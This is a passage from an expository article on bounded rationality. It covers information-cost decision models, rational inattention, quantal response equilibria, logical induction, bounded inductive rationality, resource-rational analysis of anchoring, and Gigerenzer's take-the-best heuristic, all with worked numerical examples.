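The maximum of F, (1/β) log Z, is the value of the whole decision to the agent after subtracting the information term. At β = 1, this is 1.31, which is an expected utility of 1.58 minus 0.27 for the 0.38 bits (0.27 nats) of information. This agent should prefer a guaranteed 1.5 to a choice among the three actions, although a perfect chooser would value that choice at 2. An agent that plans several steps ahead can use these values to allow for its own limits at later steps.

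The same expression can describe distrust of the environment. If chance picks among the three outcomes, an agent that uses β = −1 for the chance event values the gamble at 0.69 instead of 1, as if someone were partly steering events against it. As β goes to minus infinity, the agent plans for the worst case.

### Why measure the cost in bits?

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derive the cost of processing information from three assumptions about narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability of ending up in the smaller set by chance, it rises as that probability falls, and narrowing in two steps costs as much as narrowing in one. Only a negative multiple of the logarithm of that probability satisfies all three. For example, finding the suit of a hidden playing card takes 2 bits and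 then finding its rank takes about 3.7, which add up to the 5.7 bits needed to find the card directly.

Ortega and Braun also give a physical example. Pushing a gas molecule into one half of a box fixes one bit and takes a minimum of work. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions also fixes one bit, but a train takes far more work to turn than a coin. Ortega and Braun account for this by giving each device its own conversion factor between bits and work, which amounts to giving each its own β.

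An agent can follow the β formula by trial and error, without calculating Z. It draws an action from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U_max)), where U_max is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 1 in the example, it always accepts the action worth 2, accepts the one worth 1 about 37% of the time and accepts the one worth 0 about 14% of the time. It needs two draws on average, and its choices have exactly the probabilities in the table.

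Ortega and colleagues regard this as a random form of satisficing. In a simulation with a million options, the number their agent inspected depended on β and on how utility was spread across the options. Adding more options with the same spread would not have lengthened the search.

The procedure also provides a reply to the regress objection. The agent never weighs the benefit of thinking against the resources it uses. It draws samples until it accepts one, and only an outside observer sees a trade-off. But the agent needs to know U_max or an upper bound on it, and somebody has to choose β. As with bounded optimality, the designer does part of the calculation.

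### Information is not computation

Consider two combination locks with 20 digits each. The first clicks whenever a digit is right, so opening it takes at most 200 attempts. The second doesn't click until all 20 digits are right, and a machine trying a billion combinations a second would need about 1,600 years on average to open it. Yet moving from a uniform default distribution to the right combination takes 66 bits for either lock.

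The key to a cipher is like the second combination. A typical key is 128 bits long, about as much data as 16 letters of ordinary text, but finding it by trial and error takes more than 10³⁸ attempts on average. For a given β and given stakes, the formula predicts the same success rate whether the agent is searching for a secret key or looking up an equally long number in an index. It makes this mistake because it assumes that cost depends only on probability, when the difficulty of a problem also depends on whether it has structure that a clever method can use.

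Even when trial and error is the only method, a fixed price per bit understates the cost of long searches. Each bit represents a doubling of the search, so going from a billion draws to two billion costs the same as going from one draw to two. Suppose that one option in a trillion is worth 30, the others are worth nothing, and the default is uniform. At β = 1, the formula implies that the agent picks the valuable option 91% of the time, since finding it costs only about 28 units of utility. The trial-and-error procedure would need about 900 billion draws. If each draw cost 0.02, as each offer did in the earlier search example, the search would cost about 18 billion units of utility for a gain of 30.

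Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between information costs and computing time or memory "is not known". They mainly intend the theory for very large sets of options with no useful structure. The silent lock is one such case, and a longer search there does at least take more bits. Later work, such as *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019), has tried to give the cost a firmer basis.

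Another defence reinterprets the bits. According to *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020), they can serve as a rough proxy for the processing a decision requires, but they can also measure the capacity of a channel that carries instructions to a muscle or motor. Bits are the right unit for a channel, so the lock example doesn't count against this second interpretation. Under it, however, the theory explains why an agent executes its decisions imprecisely and leaves out the work of reaching them.

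Researchers still use the logarithmic measure. *Efficiency-Complexity Tradeoff and Constrained Percolation* (Baryshnikov and Onaran, 2026) gives an introductory example in which an agent crosses a long series of layers, and each available step takes a random time that averages 1. The agent takes about 1 unit of time per layer if it has no choice of steps, but the paper's formula implies that the fastest route takes about 0.23 per layer when there are two options at every step. There are then more than a billion routes through 30 layers, but specifying one takes 30 bits.

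### Units, duplicates and defaults

The β formula depends only on the product of β and utility, so doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. An agent with β = 1 for payoffs in euros therefore has β = 0.01 for the same payoffs in cents. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't fix a unit of utility, so you can't tell from β = 1 alone how well an agent chooses.

Defenders can reply that β is an exchange rate, so its value depends on the units. The agent in the example uses 0.38 bits whether its payoffs are in euros or cents. This is a good reply, but it means that the β values of two agents can't be compared without a common scale of utility. It also complicates Ortega and Braun's suggestion that β can represent the number of options an agent samples before taking the best. If every utility doubles, an agent that takes the best of two draws behaves the same way because the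 ranking hasn't changed, but an agent with a fixed β makes fewer mistakes. Their theorem guarantees a close match only when β is large, in which case both agents nearly always choose the best option.

Duplicating an action can also change the prediction. Suppose the action worth 2 is listed twice, perhaps because two identical buses go to the same place. With a uniform default over the four entries and β = 1, the chance of taking either bus is 80%, up from 67% with only one.

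Ortega and colleagues avoid this by splitting the original default probability of one third between the two entries. The prediction then stays at 67%, and the number of draws doesn't change. Ortega and Braun add that a new menu may change β as well as the default. Splitting the default works if you know in advance which entries are duplicates. Letting β change makes the theory much harder to test, since almost any change in behaviour could come from a change in β.

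The default matters just as much when there are no duplicates. If the agent in the example starts with a 1% chance of choosing the best action and splits the rest evenly between the other two, its expected utility at β = 1 drops from 1.58 to 0.78. An action with a default probability of zero stays at zero for every β, so even at infinite β the agent chooses perfectly only among actions with a nonzero default probability. An expert whose habits already favour the right action may do very well at β = 0, so zero β produces trivial behaviour only if the default doesn't reflect the agent's evidence and goals.

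### Paying for attention

The economist Christopher Sims developed a closely related theory of perception. Most people respond to only a small part of the information they could look up about prices, interest rates and their own finances. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) treats each person as a communication channel with limited capacity, and assumes that people use that capacity for the information that matters most to their decisions.

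A common version replaces the fixed capacity with a price. Let x be the state of the world and y the action. The agent decides how its actions should depend on the state in order to maximise

E[ U(y, x) ] − λ I(y; x)

I(y; x) is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. It is zero if the agent acts without looking. As Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show, the best behaviour takes a form that depends on both the payoffs and the agent's prior beliefs:

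P(y | x) = P(y) exp(U(y, x)/λ) / Σ P(z) exp(U(z, x)/λ)

This is the β formula with β = 1/λ. The default P(y) is now the agent's overall frequency of taking action y, which the optimisation determines rather than being assumed. It therefore adjusts to duplicates, because an agent gains nothing from the information needed to tell identical options apart.

Suppose a commuter has two roads to work, and each morning one is clear and the other is jammed. Taking the clear road is worth 1. At λ = 1, if each road is clear on half of all mornings, the commuter checks the traffic just closely enough to choose correctly 73% of the time. If the north road is clear on 60% of mornings, the commuter takes it 72% of the time. Once the north road is clear on more than about 73% of mornings, the commuter always takes it without checking the traffic.

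Sims found a similar simplification in a model of saving. A person whose wealth could be anything between 0 and 1 spends it over two periods. With full information, the best plan is to spend half in each, so spending varies continuously with wealth. In one solution with limited attention, the person spends exactly 0.4 in the first period 72% of the time. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in a review also titled *Rational Inattention*, give the example of a shop that could charge any price but keeps alternating between a regular price and a sale price.

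To estimate λ, a researcher has to know the payoffs and observe choices in different states. The formula implies

log [ P(y | x) / P(z | x) ] = (U(y, x) − U(z, x))/λ + a constant

When the north road is clear on 60% of mornings, the commuter takes it on 87% of clear mornings and 48% of jammed ones. Between clear and jammed mornings, the log odds of taking it fall by 2, from 1.93 to −0.07, and its payoff advantage also falls by 2, from 1 to −1, so the researcher can conclude that λ is 1. The constant in the log odds, 0.93, measures the commuter's bias towards the north road.

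Sims restricts the theory to information that is freely available but takes attention to use. A clinical trial of a new drug and a step outside to check for rain each yield one bit if yes and no are equally likely, but Sims thinks it is "no help to decision making" to treat both as bits under a capacity limit. The same objection applies to treating a hard calculation and an easy one as equal just because their answers are the same length.

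### Players who make mistakes

In a game, each player's best action depends on how often the others make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume that players choose better strategies more often, though not always, and expect the same of everyone else. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds in this noisy way to the others' actual choice probabilities. In the most common version, each player follows the logit rule. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) points out that this rule is the β formula with a uniform default.

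Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first gets 4 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails. The second gets 1 if the choices differ. All other payoffs are 0. In the standard Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses heads only half the time despite the larger prize, because the second could exploit any bias. The second chooses heads 20% of the time.

With β = 1, the first player chooses heads 72% of the time and the second 39%. Raising β to 5 brings these figures to about 63% and 22%, closer to the Nash equilibrium. The first player chooses heads half the time at the Nash equilibrium, but also at β = 0, where both players choose at random, and more often in between. A 50% rate for that player is therefore not enough to tell whether the players are perfectly rational or choosing at random.

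McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and that as the errors disappear, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium, usually singling out one when a game has several. They fitted the model to data from various experiments by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter value that makes the observed choices most probable. One of their examples was a lopsided heads-or-tails game from experiments by Jack Ochs, which the computer notebook *Doing statistical game theory* also analyses. For a single decision with known payoffs, the best-fitting β is the one whose predicted average utility equals the observed average. In the three-action example, an observed average of 1.58 therefore gives β = 1.

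A good fit may be weak evidence for the theory. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any such game. The logit version with a single β is much more restrictive, because better strategies must be more common than worse ones. But this restriction disappears if researchers can choose the default freely. They could set it equal to whatever people did, set β to zero and get a perfect fit.

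Rational inattention has a similar problem if the cost of information can take any form. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can then match any model in a broad family of random-choice models, for one given prior. A serious test therefore has to fix the cost and the default in advance, or estimate β in one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. If people in the three-action example choose the best action 67% of the time, doubling every payoff should raise this to 87%, provided the default stays the same and the price of information is constant.

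## Uncertainty about calculations not yet done

An agent deciding whether to do a calculation needs a probability for each possible result, such as an even chance that option B is worth 8. But if the calculation uses only what the agent already knows, the result follows from the agent's beliefs. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about anything that follows from one's beliefs, so these probabilities need some other justification.

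### Doubt about provable statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose output you haven't seen. You may be unsure of the output because a coin toss determined the input, in which case thinking won't help and you have to look at the coin. Or you may know the input and the program but not have worked out the result, which you can do just by thinking, for example if the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

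In slides on the same work, Garrabrant and colleagues compare a ten-sided die that nobody has looked at with the tenth digit of √10. After a minute's thought, a sensible person gives each a 10% chance of being a 7. More thought doesn't change the figure for the die, but it might lower the figure for √10 to 1% after a day and eventually to 0%.

Probability theory doesn't allow the 10% or the 1% about √10, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and the digit follows from arithmetic. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested applying the rule only to implications the reasoner has proved. This permits doubt about the digit but doesn't determine how much, so 1% and 99% are equally acceptable before the proof.

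The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for bets on provable statements. If you give a digit far into π a 10% chance of being a 7, you will pay 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is. A bookmaker who has worked out that the digit is a 3 can sell you this bet and be certain of winning. To be safe from every bookmaker, you would have to know everything that any of them could work out.

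More computing power wouldn't remove the difficulty, because no computer can make perfect inferences about arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computer program can calculate a coherent probability function that gives every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1. With such a program, you could go through all the sentences of arithmetic one by one, accepting either the sentence or its negation and always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The result would be a computable, consistent theory that answers every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

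Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of uncertainty about calculations not yet done. A computer should be able to apply the theory. Its probabilities should eventually become consistent, and they should respect simple relationships between statements much sooner. For example, a reasoner who knows that a program can't output both 0 and 1 shouldn't give each a probability of 100% while waiting for it to finish. Without better evidence, the reasoner should consider how often similar statements are true. No method can have all 17 properties. For instance, a computable method that becomes consistent in the limit can't also become certain of every general claim whose instances all turn out to be true.

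### Prices on sentences

Logical induction keeps the Dutch book but limits how much computation the bookmaker can use. Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language such as that of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy and sell at its published prices.

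A slow process proves theorems. By day n it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders try to profit from gaps between the prices and the truth. A trader can be any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the program's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the basic rules of logic and the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. Suppose that a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and that the proof appears on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $10, and from day 20 onwards it makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

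A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. If the process proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the trader has paid $5 for shares worth at least $10.

The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A series of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

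### How the algorithm sets the prices

Suppose that at price p, an optimistic trader orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares in some sentence, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. If it were the only trader, the algorithm could set the price at 60 cents, and no trade would take place. If a pessimistic trader also orders 5 × (0.2 − p) shares, the two orders cancel at about 47 cents, where the optimist buys the 1.33 shares that the pessimist sells, and any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

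The algorithm combines many traders in this way and adds more each day. It caps each trader's losses and weights the traders so that their total possible losses are finite. Since the combined order is always close to zero, the traders as a group can't make unlimited profits. No single trader can either, because the others would have to lose without limit.

This works only if a trader's orders change gradually with the price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader buys a share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, no price balances the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every order to be a continuous function of the prices, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

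### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the prices lacked some desirable property. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. So each price must settle to a limit. Similar arguments show that the limits obey all the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0.

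Logical inductors learn to price theorems correctly before anyone proves them. A much simpler method, pricing every sentence at 0 and raising the price to 1 if a proof appeared, could also bring every theorem to 1 eventually, but only after a proof appeared. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For any particular input n, the statement that the output will be 0, 1 or 2 can be proved by running the program. This might take centuries, although writing the statement down takes a moment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

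An inductor's prices for claims about the digits of π depend on how far out the digits are. A program can compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so a trader can know it by day n, and the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n has to approach $0 or $1. For the inductor to be unable to compute the digit by day n, the digit's position must grow much faster than n. One such position is a tower of n twos, which is 16 on day 3, 65,536 on day 4 and a number with almost 20,000 digits on day 5. If such digits look random to every reasoner with as much computing time as the inductor, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could repeatedly sell a share and wait for the proof before selling another, making an average of 5 cents per share.

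Logical inductors also learn what their own current probabilities are and come to trust their future probabilities more than their present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of the 17 requirements, computability and resistance to efficient traders, but proved that it meets ten others. This is the best evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning with limited resources.

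### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor doesn't make decisions. An agent could try to maximise expected utility using the inductor's probabilities, but it would then need probabilities for the results of actions it won't take, and the market never receives evidence on whether those are right.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by judging an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. In each round t, the agent chooses an option from a list, estimates the reward for that option, and then receives a reward r(t) between 0 and 1. The theory compares the agent with hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward. A class of hypotheses might contain every rule that a program can compute within some time limit, or every program that fits in 8 megabytes.

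Write e(t) for the agent's estimate and h(t) for a hypothesis's promise. The theory sets two conditions:

no overestimation: the average of e(t) − r(t) over all rounds so far has a limit of at most 0

coverage: if h(t) > e(t) in infinitely many rounds, the sum of r(t) − h(t) over the rounds in which the agent tests the hypothesis goes to minus infinity along those rounds

The agent can test a hypothesis only by taking the option it recommends. Coverage means that if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent can keep rejecting it only if it also keeps testing it and finds that the rewards fall short of what was promised. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least as high as the rewards promised by any hypothesis whose promises hold up. Because the agent can't overestimate, it must also earn at least that much.

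Suppose the agent chooses in each round t between a sure payment x and a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment is always x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of the bet average 0.5, about 0.01 more than promised. The estimate must therefore also eventually be at least 0.49, and hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this minimum to 0.5. To earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average, the agent has to learn to take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5, with the frequency of exceptions falling to zero.

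The general theorem covers any option whose payoffs look like random draws with known averages to every method that uses no more computing time than the agent. In the long run, the agent will earn at least those averages. It learns to treat a pseudo-random lottery like a real one, as Savage's bettor would like to treat a remote digit of π.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but each one also receives a small allowance that adds up to infinity over time, so it can always be tested again.

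The theory also handles problems in which the environment predicts the agent. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew everything its beliefs imply would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the safe option in nearly every round, because the risky one gives 0 whenever the agent tries it.

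### Cooperation without looking ahead

Two such agents can also play against each other, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. If a pattern of play gives each player more than it could guarantee itself regardless of what the other does, then some pair of agents that meet the conditions will converge to play as close to that pattern as you like.

In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, the most a player can guarantee itself is 1, by defecting. The theorem therefore allows two agents to cooperate nearly all the time, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. This can happen if both agents test defection in the same rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 4 then gets only 1, less than it promised. If the opponent always cooperated, the same hypothesis would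 get 4 every time, and the agent would learn to defect.

The theorem shows that such agents can cooperate, but it doesn't predict that they will. A pattern of 99% mutual defection and 1% mutual cooperation gives each player 1.02, so the theorem allows that too.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests a related use for logical induction, in games where each player can read the other's program. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Within a given computing budget, it either finds the proof or doesn't. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to its opponent cooperating and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

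### Guarantees without a date

These theorems describe what happens eventually and allow almost any behaviour before then. If you change all of a logical inductor's prices to zero for the first billion days, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite amount in that time. An agent can also choose at random for the first billion rounds and still satisfy Oesterheld and colleagues' two conditions.

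The proofs give some idea of how long prices might take to improve. One uses a trader that buys a share in an underpriced theorem, waits for the proof, and then buys another. If the proof of the nth theorem appears on day 10ⁿ⁻¹, a share bought on day 2 pays off on day 10. The next, bought on day 11, pays off on day ten billion, and the one after that on a day whose number has about ten billion digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders could profit faster but admit that the known bounds on how quickly prices improve are poor.

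Mercier and colleagues raise this objection to probabilities that a computer can calculate only in the limit, such as the final prices of a logical inductor. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast their estimates approach the limit. Without such a rate, you can't tell whether the current estimate is close to the final value.

The auction's delays are easier to calculate. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of an allowance, the hypothesis in place i on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis keeps winning with a truthful promise of 0.5, and only one other hypothesis recommends an option that always pays 1. That other hypothesis must accumulate more than 0.5 before it can win an auction. This takes until round 4 if it is second on the list, about round 150,000 if it is fifth, and about round 3 × 10²¹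 if it is tenth.

A more generous allowance, with √n in place of n, would let the tenth hypothesis win by about round 660. But the agent may then overestimate its rewards by more, because the total allowance limits its overestimation. At round 660, the limit on the average overestimate would be 0.12 per round instead of 0.02. Both allowances satisfy the theory, so the designer must decide how quickly the agent should test new ideas.

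Running time is a serious problem for logical induction in particular. Its algorithm has to find prices that balance all the traders' orders at once, and pricing 20 sentences to the nearest cent allows about 10⁴⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The auction, by contrast, needs only slightly more time per round than its slowest hypotheses, if you ignore constant factors.

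Oesterheld and colleagues reply that we shouldn't expect more. They argue that no theory could tell us how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept today on an unproved conjecture. Bounded optimality defines the best program for a given machine without giving a general method of finding it, while the auction is a general method that guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. Neither theory offers much reassurance to an agent that has to make one important decision tomorrow.

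### Rational compared with whom?

Both theories are still useful as definitions, because they make rationality relative to a class of rivals. An agent that satisfies either theory for one class also satisfies it for every smaller class within it, so a larger class sets a stricter standard. The polynomial time limit on traders isn't essential to logical induction, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a tighter limit would give a "dumber" inductor that runs faster.

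Depending on the class of hypotheses, the theory ranges from trivial to impossible to satisfy. If the class is empty, an agent that always estimates zero satisfies the theory, even if it chooses at random. If the class contains every computable hypothesis, no computable agent can satisfy the theory, except in degenerate cases. This is because, for any computable agent, the class includes a hypothesis that simulates the agent, always recommends a different option and promises a reward of 1. The agent never follows this recommendation, so it never tests the hypothesis and has no grounds for rejecting it. The same argument applies to classes with a time limit, so an agent always needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers.

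A stricter standard also takes longer to meet. If the agent tests one hypothesis at a time, testing 1,000 hypotheses 100 times each takes 100,000 rounds, and testing a million takes 100 million. Some pairs of classes can't be ranked because neither contains the other, as may happen when one agent covers every small neural network and another covers every short program.

Researchers are still looking for weaker standards that a reasoner can meet at a definite time. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and "A implies B". Such an agent could remain unsure of a theorem until it had worked through the steps. They leave open how to turn this into a computable theory of logical learning.

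*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bounded Dutch books as a definition of understanding for language models and as an objective for training them. How demanding this test is depends on how much computation the bookmaker can use. If a model's probabilities for the only two possible outcomes add up to more than 1, a bookmaker needs only simple arithmetic to guarantee a profit. If the model is confident but wrong about what a slow program will output, only a bookmaker with time to run the program can be certain of winning. Any index of incoherence based on what a bookmaker could win must therefore specify the bookmaker's computational limit.

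## Do people and neural networks use limited resources well?

Bounded optimality gives a designer the goal of finding the best program a given machine can run. Psychologists have borrowed the definition to study the human brain, whose program nobody has seen. If evolution and experience have fitted people's ways of thinking to the limits of their brains, the best method for a brain with those limits is a good first guess at the method people use.

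### The best method for a limited mind

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a procedure for research. They define the best heuristic, meaning the best method for making a particular judgment or decision, as

h* = argmax ( E[ u(result) ] − E[ cost(t, ρ, λ) ] ), over all heuristics h that the brain can carry out

u(result) is the value of the judgment or decision the heuristic produces. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (t), how much mental capacity it uses (ρ) and how much that capacity would be worth in other uses (λ). Both terms are averages over the situations a person faces, so the best heuristic can still fail badly in a particular case. A second version of the formula also averages over possible environments, because people have limited information about their own.

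Stigler's car buyer had to work out when to stop searching. Lieder and Griffiths don't think people solve their formula. They think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already supplied good heuristics for most decisions, so a person only has to follow one. The researcher is the one who does the optimising, in five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some mental ability solves, and its ideal solution.
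2. Propose the basic operations the mind could use and what each one costs.
3. Find the method that best trades accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions about the problem or the limits and repeat, or stop if they are already realistic.

A researcher may stop at the last step of the procedure even though people still fall well short of the predicted performance, and so may conclude that people use their resources badly. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they describe some shortfalls. For instance, people gather more evidence than they should before answering in simple perceptual decisions. In research on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but their individual planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about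 55% of the time.

The gap between 86% and 55% matters for the whole approach. When many methods perform almost equally well, people face little pressure to adopt the best one, and researchers can infer little from a high score about which method a person is using.

### Anchoring as sampling that stops early

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have just considered, called the anchor, and adjust away from it, but not far enough.

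Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, proposed that people can make the best use of their time by stopping early when they adjust an estimate away from an anchor. Their model treats adjustment as Markov chain Monte Carlo that starts at the anchor. Stopping early leaves the estimate near the anchor, but every further step takes time. The model sets the number of steps to minimise the expected loss from time spent plus the expected loss from error.

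In a simplified version, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the truth, anchors are typically 20 units away from it, and each step and each unit of error subtracts 1 point. The best number of steps is then seven, which takes the person 52% of the way to the truth. If a step subtracts only half a point, the best number is 14, which takes the person 77% of the way. The person must choose the number of steps without knowing how far off this particular anchor is, so the remaining bias grows in proportion to that distance.

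Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested these predictions with a game about buses. Players saw a timetable, ten examples of earlier departures and the time at which a commuter reached the stop. They clicked on a timeline to predict when the commuter's bus would leave. Each prediction earned up to 100 points, worth one cent. Depending on the condition, players lost 30 points per second taken, 10 points per unit of error, both or neither. The researchers recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. The remaining 24 each made 20 predictions under all four conditions.

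Nobody gave the players an anchor in this experiment, so the researchers inferred one from the pattern of errors. Players overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, as if they started at about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the truth. The average adjustment varied with the costs:

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
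| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Both effects are large and in the predicted direction. The same two effects appeared in a second experiment, in which players were given an anchor. That matters because some earlier researchers had concluded that people adjust only from anchors they come up with themselves.

However, chance affects these percentages, because the experiment compared each prediction with the bus's actual departure time, which was partly random. Suppose a bus is equally likely to be 0, 10 or 20 minutes late and nothing reveals which. The best forecast is always 10, so even a perfect forecaster would overestimate short delays and underestimate long ones, and would appear to have adjusted by 0%. Some of the missing 59% is therefore random variation that nobody could have predicted. The differences between the conditions are better evidence, since the buses were about equally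 unpredictable in all of them.

Those differences show that people adjust more when accuracy is rewarded and less when taking time is penalized. Many theories predict this, including any in which people simply try harder for money. To show that people stop at the best point, a researcher would also have to know how much players valued their own time. When players lost points for errors but not for time, more thought could only help their scores, yet the average adjustment was only 58%. This may have been sensible for someone who could gain at most a cent per prediction and wanted to finish, but the experiment didn't measure how much players valued their time.

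### Take-the-best

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues agree that people use simple heuristics, but reject explaining them as optimisation under constraints. Adding the time and effort that thinking takes to an optimisation problem usually makes it harder to solve. And when nobody can list the possible outcomes, there is no optimum to calculate. Gigerenzer and his colleagues instead study ecological rationality, which means how well a heuristic fits the environment in which people use it. Researchers can measure this by comparing several methods on real data, without knowing the best possible method.

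Lieder and Griffiths can answer the first objection because, in their theory, people never solve the harder problem. But psychologists still have to solve it, and Lieder and Griffiths concede that researchers have so far done so only for laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure.

Gigerenzer's best-known heuristic is take-the-best, which decides which of two things scores higher on some measure. Suppose you want to know which of two cities has more people, and you know some yes-or-no facts about each, called cues. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs of cities that it distinguishes. Take-the-best works as follows:

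1. Check the most valid cue, such as whether the city is a national capital.
2. If only one of the cities has it, choose that city and stop.
3. Otherwise, move on to the next most valid cue.
4. If no cue distinguishes the cities, guess.

Take-the-best ignores every cue after the first one that differs between the options. If one city has a major airport and the other has a university, a cathedral and a football team, and the airport is the most valid of these cues, the heuristic chooses the city with the airport.

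In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit a set of data. They also tested tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them equal weight, and a method that checks the cues in random order. They used 20 data sets on subjects ranging from house prices to school dropout rates. Each method learned from half the cases in a data set and then predicted the other half.

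| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression ranked first on the cases it had learned from but third on new ones. Take-the-best predicted the new cases most accurately, using less than a third of the cues.

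### Why ignoring information can help

This result is surprising because regression can imitate take-the-best. With three cues, weights of 4, 2 and 1 lead to exactly the same choices, since the first cue outweighs the other two combined. Regression lost because it had to estimate its weights from a small number of cases, not because its formula was too simple to make the right choices.

Statisticians divide a method's expected squared error on new cases into three parts:

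expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's average prediction would be from the truth if it learned from many different samples. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the data that no method can predict. A simple method usually has more bias and less variance than a flexible one.

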